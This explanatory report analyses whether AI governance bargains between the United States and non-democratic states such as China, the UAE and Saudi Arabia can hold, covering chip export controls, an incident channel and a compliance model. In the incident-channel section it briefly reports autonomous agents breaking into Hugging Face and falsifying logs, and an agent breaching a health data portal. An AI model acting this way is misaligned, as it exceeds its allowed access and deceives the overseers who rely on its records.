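# Stability of AI governance bargains with non-democratic states

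## What is an AI governance bargain, and why might the other side's political system matter?

An AI governance bargain is an arrangement in which states accept limits, conditions or disclosure requirements on artificial intelligence in return for something from each other. Such bargains mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Several now under discussion would be between the United States and a non-democratic state, meaning one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and competitive elections. A bargain is stable if each party keeps preferring compliance to cheating or leaving, even as circumstances change, and signing in good faith does not guarantee this.

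### Four kinds of bargain

The least demanding kind of bargain is a communication channel, in which each government agrees to warn the other of certain events and neither gives up any capability. The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is an example. Governments gain little by breaking such a bargain, but it also restrains them very little.

In a second kind of bargain, a supplier state allows sales of advanced chips to a buyer that agrees to guard them, report on them or keep them away from third parties. The American chip deals with Gulf monarchies take this form. The supplier has leverage because it can withhold the next shipment. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers and AI risk, Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips when Washington threatened to restrict deliveries, and Chinese imports of servers from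 Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. The leverage fails if the buyer does not want the chips. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it, to protect its own chip industry.

Mutual limits on development are a more demanding kind of bargain. Each side caps something it would otherwise expand, such as the computing power behind its largest models or the use of AI to automate AI research. The main example is a pacing deal, so far only a proposal, in which rival states would slow frontier development together. Each state would have a strong temptation to cheat, because it would pull ahead if it secretly carried on while its rival kept to the limit.

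The last kind is a jointly run institution or project. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose something close to this in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They argue that ordinary arms control suits AI poorly. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, but military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see both military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable from outside. Companies would join to win government business and avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. The cartel would be looser than a shared laboratory because its members would still build their own systems.

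### Why chips are the usual object of control

Developers need computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms to build an AI system, and proposals for control often focus on compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the full case for this focus. GovAI's plain-language version, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, describes four properties that make compute suitable for control. Training an advanced system requires tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to buy or run unnoticed. Chips are physical goods, so a government can withhold them from a particular buyer. Inspectors can count them and measure their use. Finally, very few firms can make them. 80,000 Hours notes that a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019.

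Algorithms and model weights have none of these properties. Anyone who learns an algorithm can use it. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. They fit in a file, and once a company publishes that file, as most leading Chinese developers do, nobody can recall it. A rival can also copy a good part of a model's ability without the file through distillation, which means putting millions of questions to the stronger model and training its own on the answers. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, claims that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

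80,000 Hours recounts an episode that shows the difference. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, and planned to fly home with the finished model. The data and the model could cross a border in luggage, while the servers stayed in Malaysia, where a government could find them.

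Governments can find chips, but they do not necessarily do so. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by a research organisation, puts the compute smuggled into China through 2025 at the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. Some of it may have come through Malaysia, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Although American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, they long left those companies free to rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Washington has since tightened the rules on renting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

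### China, the Gulf and Russia

China matters most because it is the only rival developer near the frontier. On Epoch AI's capability index, which covers models released up to December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. CAISI also says the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes that, suggesting that the agency probably has a political agenda and citing independent measures on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag by four to seven months, down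 from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

A single release can make the gap between Chinese and American AI look closed when it has closed only for some skills. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to tests of front-end coding in which it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, against 28.5 for the leading American models. In 41 exercises in exploiting software flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which the leading models did in about 20. These cyber results bear more directly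 on security than the coding results do.

How large the gap looks also depends on whether it is measured in score or in time. Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap at only 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), but a small difference in score can still take months to make up. More recently, Tom's Hardware reported a gap of six to seven months between two current models, and said that tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation could widen it to nine.

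The American lead in compute is much larger, though its size depends on what one counts. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario exercise and a weaker source, puts the Chinese share at 11%, measured by electrical power. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to 1, more than double the ratio implied by the customs figures. None of these figures directly measures the compute that Chinese developers can actually use, which is the figure a bargain would need. Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon.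 Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

China stays close to the United States in AI with so little compute partly by following American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not copy American models, reuse proven methods and pick up leaked ideas. If so, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the article concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without necessarily needing an agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would be enough. She asked people in Washington how far ahead was far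 enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If she is right, American willingness to bargain depends as much on how threatening China seems as on any benchmark.

The Gulf monarchies have produced no frontier model. They matter as hosts and investors because they can offer energy and capital to companies that want to build data centres. A supplier's concern is who ends up using the chips. Epoch AI warned in its April 2026 newsletter on the war in Iran that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

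Russia is not a leading AI developer, but it is a nuclear power. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to give a state a reliable first strike or a perfect defence against nuclear attack. If he is right, a state far ahead in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, so Russia would keep a say over limits on military AI however few chips it owns.

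### How researchers measure regime type

Regime type is the kind of political system a state has. The most detailed current data come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. A simpler scheme, Regimes of the World, sorts countries into four types. The definitions below follow Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2026) and *Democracy* (2026), and the counts and examples follow *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

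| Type | Test | Countries, 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multi-party elections for the chief executive or the legislature | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia |
| Electoral autocracy | Multi-party elections, without the freedoms that would make them free and fair | 57 | Russia, India |
| Electoral democracy | Meaningful, free and fair multi-party elections | 56 | United States, Brazil |
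| Liberal democracy | The same, plus individual and minority rights, equality before the law and an executive under the constraint of courts and legislature | 31 | Japan, Australia |

Some countries are hard to classify as either democracies or autocracies. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies but allow for anything from 74 to 95, because 21 countries are too close to the boundary to classify confidently. In their ratings, the United States stopped being a liberal democracy in 2025, after more than 50 years as one, and its score for the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in one year. These ratings are expert judgements and open to dispute, but they matter here because a common reason for trusting a democracy's promises is that other institutions can hold its leader to them.

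Much of the older statistical work on war and alliances relies on another dataset, Polity, which rates each state's institutions from −10 (hereditary monarchy) to +10 (consolidated democracy). Its coders look at how a country chooses its executive, what constrains that executive and how open political competition is. Researchers often count a state as democratic if it scores +6 or higher.

A low score on either scale shows how far a country is from democracy but reveals little about what kind of autocracy it is. China is a single-party state with a large bureaucracy, Saudi Arabia is a family monarchy, and Russia holds elections but concentrates power in one man. These states differ in who could restrain or replace a ruler who broke an agreement, and in how well the state could make its own companies comply. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza,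 Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes how China's control over society rests on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations that existed long before its cameras, whereas other governments now buy surveillance as a finished package. The paper also observes that public protest in China has continued to rise, and that the Communist Party worries about it. Even a ruler whom voters cannot remove may therefore care how the public reacts.

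### Two intuitions to test

There are arguments both ways about whether autocracies are less likely than democracies to keep agreements. Many people distrust autocracies because they have no free press to expose a violation and no court or parliament to stop one, and because a single leader can change his mind. The democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other, seems to support this view, though it concerns wars rather than promises. On the other hand, an autocrat may hold office for decades, while an election can bring in a government that wants to abandon its predecessor's deals.

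The worry that a government would misuse AI is often confused with the worry that it would break an agreement. Anthropic singles out the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule, and cites its use of AI for censorship, repression and hacking. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so its account calls for some care. But even if the account is entirely accurate, a government could do all of these things and still keep the agreements it signs.

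There are two problems with the second intuition, that enforcement by hardware makes trust unnecessary. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or server that reports on its use or restricts it. If a chip could not run outside an agreed location, or above an agreed scale, the buyer's political system would seem not to matter. But the restriction would apply only to chips with the function built in. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027, so a function built in by American companies would not cover the remaining third. The buyer would also have to trust the seller not to use the same function to switch the chips off in an unrelated dispute.

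## Which AI bargains with non-democratic states exist today, and how have they held?

The United States has only a few AI arrangements with non-democratic states, all recent. It has agreed with China to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. It lets American companies sell China some chips under licence, on terms that have changed several times. It has also made it possible for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy better chips than China can, in return for investment and security promises. None of these arrangements is based on a treaty, and either side could end them quickly.

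### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Joe Biden left office. That November in Lima, Biden and President Xi Jinping reached a narrower agreement, affirming that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provided for no inspections, which would have achieved little anyway because an outsider cannot tell from a missile or a submarine how far the people giving the orders rely on software. The promise also required little of either government. The United States had already adopted the same rule in its 2022 nuclear policy review, and neither country had shown any wish to let a machine decide on a launch. Neither government has publicly gone back on the statement, but that is weak evidence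 of good faith because neither had a reason to break it.

Donald Trump's administration restarted the talks. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI alongside trade just before Xi's return visit to Washington. When that visit ended on 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel, and China confirmed both the next day.

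The US and Chinese governments each published their own text. Berkowitz (2026) quoted the American text in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted the Chinese text. China's comment on the terminology comes from a separate ministry statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
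|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

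The texts describe the same dialogue and channel, and differ only in the name. The name has no practical effect, but the two governments gave different accounts of whether they had agreed on it, and they have no joint text to settle the matter. A dispute over what counts as an "incident" would be more serious, and the published wording does not define the term.

Two recent incidents show why both governments might want a channel. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such an agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American attack.

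Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a working channel would require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the warnings. Political systems matter because the easiest way to break this bargain is to withhold a warning. China could learn about the OpenAI incidents from the press, but American officials are less likely to learn from Chinese newspapers that a Chinese agent has escaped its developer's control, so they would depend more on Beijing's willingness to tell them.

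Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but it is unclear whether the AI dialogue held a separate session. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, share good practice in testing advanced models and establish the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Neither CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* nor The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* described a separate meeting of officials or a working channel. In its official account of the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI. The White House had not yet published its own account when these reports appeared.

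The most specific result was an understanding on military AI, and its details come from Bessent alone. He described it in two ways in a television interview on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second version would let a drone choose its own targets in a battle a general had ordered, while the first would not.

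Chinese accounts do not show which version is right. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi said AI should always remain under human control. He had said much the same in Washington in September, and this wording does not mention military operations. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

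The dialogue, the incident channel and the statements on human control are all confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Bessent insisted that the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Rivals can agree on such measures because they give up little, but this also means they lose little by withdrawing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship can accommodate, VOA reported.

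The two countries' talks on safety at sea show how this happens. Under a 1998 agreement, American and Chinese officers met regularly to review dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024. Dangerous encounters continued in the meantime, and in October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China also suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

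In each of these cases, China withdrew from the talks to protest about something else, which it could do without cheating. It withdrew when tension was high and the talks were most useful. China could do this because the United States wanted the meetings more. American forces operate close to China's coast, so rules that make encounters safer also make those operations easier, and China has an interest in keeping them risky. An AI channel would be less one-sided, since a runaway AI agent could harm either country, but a crisis over Taiwan could close it just as quickly.

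The AI talks have survived one small test. Washington announced new chip restrictions days before the Shenzhen summit, and although Beijing threatened countermeasures, Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport. Xi had other reasons to do so, including a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The talks also depend heavily on the two men. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he has two years left in office, and his party lost both chambers of Congress in November. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. She added that the Chinese see infighting in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to".

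### Chip sales to China

The trade in chips is a looser bargain than the talks. The United States decides what Nvidia and its competitors may sell to China and on what conditions, and the Chinese government decides whether its companies may buy. Neither has promised the other that its policy will stay the same. Much of the dispute has concerned two Nvidia chips: the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within American limits, and the more powerful H200.

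| Date | Government | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | United States | Required a licence for the H20, which in effect stopped sales |
| July 2025 | United States | Told Nvidia that it would grant the licences |
| July 2025 | China | Summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20 |
| August 2025 | United States | Arranged to take 15% of the revenue from H20 sales |
| August 2025 | China | Discouraged companies from buying the H20 |
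| December 2025 | United States | Said that it would allow H200 sales in return for 25% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | United States | Put the terms for the H200 into a regulation |
| January 2026 | China | Told companies to hold off on buying the H200 |
| November 2026 | United States | Extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |

In the eight months from April to December, the American government went from blocking the H20 chip to offering the H200, which is more than six times as powerful by the government's own measure, total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800. China had not broken an agreement in April or made a new promise about AI by December. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked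 the July decision on the H20 to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

The January 2026 regulation attached security conditions. An independent laboratory had to test the chips before shipment, buyers had to show that they would not use them for military purposes, and China could receive no more than half the number that the seller supplied to American customers. An American agency can check the tests and the volumes, but it is much harder to find out what a chip does once it is in a Chinese data centre.

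American lawmakers have called for exported chips to carry tracking features, and China objects. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator cited those calls when it summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors, hidden functions through which an outsider could track or disable a chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or "kill switches", and nobody has published evidence that the H20 contains one.

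The complaint may have been partly a pretext, since Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the fear was reasonable whatever the H20 contained, because Congress was already considering a bill to require location checks. In any bargain that relies on chip sales, the features that would help the seller check that the buyer is meeting its conditions also give the buyer a reason to refuse the chips.

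By November 2026 Chinese companies were still buying few H200s. The Straits Times reported that Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. The H200 remained the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, but they could also rent American computing power abroad.

In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued a rule restricting these rentals. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give a company from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips,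 and the restricted countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold is low compared with the 300 or so servers that Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia in 2025, which would have held about 2,400 chips at the usual eight to a server.

The rule relies on data centres to know their customers. Suppliers must keep records of a data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the data centre will not provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers companies that train models for Chinese ones. It applies to chips already installed, so an operator must get permission before it starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold.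 Operators that already have such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

Advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk that they will end up elsewhere. American companies are exempt but must report every month. There is also an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products or videos, so someone will have to judge what a customer is really running.

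The rule may not last. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale read this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The law firm also pointed out that BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill that would have extended its authority. A court could decide that BIS needed that bill to issue the rule, and a later administration could withdraw it.

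Elections and courts can restrain a democratic government, but they can also undo its policies. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports country by country. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it. Many of the other reversals in the table took place within a single administration, so a change of government is only part of the explanation. A Chinese official deciding whether to rely on American chips would have to allow for reversals both between and within administrations.

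### Does dependence give the seller leverage?

The case for selling chips to a rival is partly that the rival will come to depend on them. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Once a buyer is dependent, the seller could enforce other promises by threatening to cut off supplies. Critics reply that each threat gives the buyer more reason to find another supplier, so the leverage does not last.

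The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the theory behind this dispute in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observe that global networks for finance, information and trade tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state needs domestic laws and agencies that let it do this, and its power lasts only as long as others cannot easily go around the hub.

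Advanced chips fit this description well because so few companies make them. The November rule uses both effects. Its licences create a chokepoint, and its customer checks and monthly reports create a panopticon by letting American officials monitor data centres on other continents. A tracking function inside the chip would extend that monitoring into China itself, so the dispute over back doors was also about how far American monitoring should extend.

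There is good evidence that countries with no chip industry to protect will accept conditions when they depend on foreign chips. Malaysia introduced export permits under American pressure. The Vanguard USA reported that, shortly before the new rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Malaysia cannot replace Nvidia, and it wants the investment that comes with the chips.

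China, by contrast, has turned down chips that its companies could use, which is hard to explain if it wants as much computing power as possible this year. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argued before the September summit that more curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Beijing was already pursuing self-sufficiency in 2014, when it set up a large state fund for its chip industry, eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips. The controls did not create this policy, but they made it more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

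China wants substitutes for American chips, but on Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output, it could not replace them soon. Both claims about leverage can therefore be right over different periods. China may depend on American chips for years because factories are slow to build, but it is already less willing to give anything in return for them.

The weak demand for H200s also has more than one possible explanation. Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, so they may have had little need for a chip that came with conditions and a 25% charge. If H200 orders rise as the November rule makes renting harder, the low demand was due in large part to overseas data centres. If orders stay low, Beijing is probably accepting slower progress in AI in exchange for independence.

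China also has leverage. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded a month later with sweeping controls on rare earths, which many industries need for magnets and electronics, and both sides then shelved their measures under a truce, as CNA recounted. The truce has held since October 2025 because each side can hurt the other quickly. The truce has also made both governments cautious about using their chokepoints. Trump put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen summit, saying, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there".

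Cutting off chips in response to a broken AI promise would therefore hurt the United States too. The threat to do so would be most believable if Washington reserved it for breaches of the AI bargain. So far Washington has tightened and loosened chip controls for many reasons, including trade talks, revenue and disputes within the cabinet. If the Chinese government expects new restrictions however it behaves, it has little reason to change its behaviour to avoid them.

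### Chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have far less bargaining power over chips than China does, because they want to become centres of AI but have no chip industry of their own. Since October 2023 American companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips to either country, largely because officials feared that the chips or access to them would pass to China.

G42, the Emirati company at the centre of the plans, had to choose between American and Chinese technology before it could expand. It agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, under an agreement that gave both governments security assurances. This case is the clearest support for the view that dependence gives the seller leverage, because G42 changed its suppliers before it received the chips it wanted, and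 Washington could observe at least part of the change.

Much larger deals followed when Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025. The United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and American companies would operate much of the computing. Reuters reported at the time that a draft agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies there. The Diffusion Rule would have given the UAE a standard quota of roughly 50,000 H100-class chips over three years, though governments could have negotiated for more.

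In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to bring its security regulations closer to American ones to stop chips from being diverted to third parties. Saudi Arabia's deal centres on Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia announced plans to supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years, beginning with 18,000.

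Deliveries took longer than the announcements suggested. Bloomberg reported the first licences under the UAE deal only in October 2025, and these covered American companies' projects but not G42. American officials reportedly wanted to see Emirati investment in the United States before releasing the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. For G42, that was about a third of what the draft agreement would have given it in one year.

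The delays frustrated the buyers but gave the United States a way to enforce the deals, because a supplier that releases chips in stages can see whether the buyer keeps its promises before sending more. However, the buyer cannot tell whether a pause is about security or money, and the investment terms gave Washington a reason to hold back chips even from a buyer that met every security condition.

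The November 2026 rule changed the terms again, and no Gulf government had a vote on it. Because it covers data centres everywhere, an operator in Abu Dhabi that wants to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company now needs American permission, even for chips it already has. BIS will consider such requests case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule may cost the Gulf companies little, since they would have expected limits on serving Chinese customers, but it shows that the United States can change the conditions on chips after they have been paid for.

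Who owns the chips affects how reliable these promises are. When an American company owns and runs them, its staff can see who uses them, and American courts can punish the company for breaking the rules. G42 and Humain are much closer to their governments. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Humain's chairman is Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia's effective ruler. An agreement with either company is close to an agreement with the ruling family. The ruler can make the company comply quickly, but no independent regulator or court would stop him if he ordered it to break the terms.

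American ownership does not remove the problem, because the host still controls the building, the power supply and the police. A host government could quietly let a Chinese customer use the servers through an intermediary, or demand access to the data and model weights stored on them. In a serious dispute it could seize the site. It might also threaten to do so to win concessions on something else, such as arms sales. Smuggling out a few thousand chips would be easier to hide than any of this, but would gain the host much less.

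The main restraint on a host country that might seize its chips is the value of future deliveries, which depends on how fast deliveries are growing. A country that receives 10,000 chips in the first year and twice as many each year after that will hold 70,000 after three years and expect another 80,000 in the fourth. If it seized the chips it held, it would lose more in the next year alone than it had gained. If deliveries instead stay at 10,000 a year, the country will hold 100,000 chips after ten years and expect only 10,000 more the following year. The temptation to seize them still grows, though more slowly than these totals suggest, because older chips lose value as better ones appear and a seized data centre would lose its supplier's repairs and software updates. The United States will therefore have the most leverage over the Gulf states while they are still building.

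## When does an agreement between rivals hold with no court to enforce it?

An agreement that no court can enforce lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps its promise because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. No court could make a Gulf ruler return American chips he had seized, or make Washington or Beijing keep to a limit on computing power. A ruler considering such a seizure has to weigh the immediate gain against the future deliveries he would lose.

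### The condition for compliance

Suppose that two rival states agree to limit AI development. In each period, which could be a month or a year, a state receives one of three payoffs:

- C if both states comply
- D if it cheats while the other still complies
- R if both race openly

Each state does best by cheating while its rival complies (D), less well if both comply (C), and worse still if both race (R). A state that complies while its rival cheats does worst of all. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the states faced the choice only once, both would cheat.

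States that deal with each other repeatedly also have to consider how a rival will respond to cheating, so two more quantities matter. The first, d, is the weight a state puts on the next period relative to this one. If d is 0.9, a payoff next period counts for 90% of the same payoff now, and a payoff the period after that counts for 81%. The second, the detection lag k, is the number of periods between the start of cheating and an effective response. It includes the time the other state needs to find evidence, believe it and act on it.

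Assume for now that both states race for ever once one catches the other cheating. A state that always complies receives C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats receives D for k periods and R in every period after that, which is worth [D(1 − dᵏ) + R dᵏ]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

C ≥ D(1 − dᵏ) + R dᵏ

which rearranges to

**dᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − R)**

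The left side is the weight a state gives today to the time when punishment begins. The right side compares what a state gains by cheating with what it loses when the cheating leads to a race.

If D = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and d = 0.9, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. The left side is 0.53 with a lag of six periods, so the agreement holds, but 0.48 with a lag of seven, so it fails. The total value of complying is 30, while that of cheating is 28.7 with the shorter lag and 30.9 with the longer one.

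The result depends on how much weight a government gives the next period and on the payoff from cheating. If the weight is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the government will cheat once the lag exceeds three periods. If the weight is 0.95, it will comply for any lag up to 13. With the weight at 0.9, doubling the payoff from cheating from 5 to 10 reduces the longest lag at which it will comply from six periods to two.

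*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) derives the same condition in continuous time. It allows the two states to have different payoffs, and the agreement holds only if both meet the condition. The state that gets less from an uneven deal is more tempted to cheat. Suppose the states in the example split their joint payoff of 6 into 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 3. The state receiving 2 would cheat if the lag exceeded two periods, although its partner would comply for any lag up to 13. A government that insists on better terms for itself may therefore get an agreement that does not last, unless its partner would suffer badly without any deal, as a Gulf state with no chip industry might.

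### A lead that no punishment could reverse

A detection lag of six years would be very long for an AI agreement, since governments would hope to discover large-scale cheating within months. If d is 0.9 per year and the lag is half a year, dᵏ is about 0.95, well above the 0.5 the example requires. The greater danger is that a state might use those months to gain a lead its rival could never close.

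Let q be the chance that a cheating state gains a permanent lead, worth D in every period, before the other state catches it. Punishment then follows with a probability of only 1 − q, and the condition for compliance becomes

**(1 − q)dᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − R)**

With the same payoffs and a lag of two periods, the agreement fails once q exceeds about 38%. A longer lag leaves less room for this risk:

| Detection lag (periods) | Highest chance of a permanent lead at which the agreement holds |
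|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 7 | The agreement fails even without this risk |

In practice a longer lag would probably also increase q, because the cheating state would have more time to build its lead. A permanent lead could also be worth more. If it were worth 10 in every period instead of 5, the limit for a two-period lag would fall from 38% to 15%.

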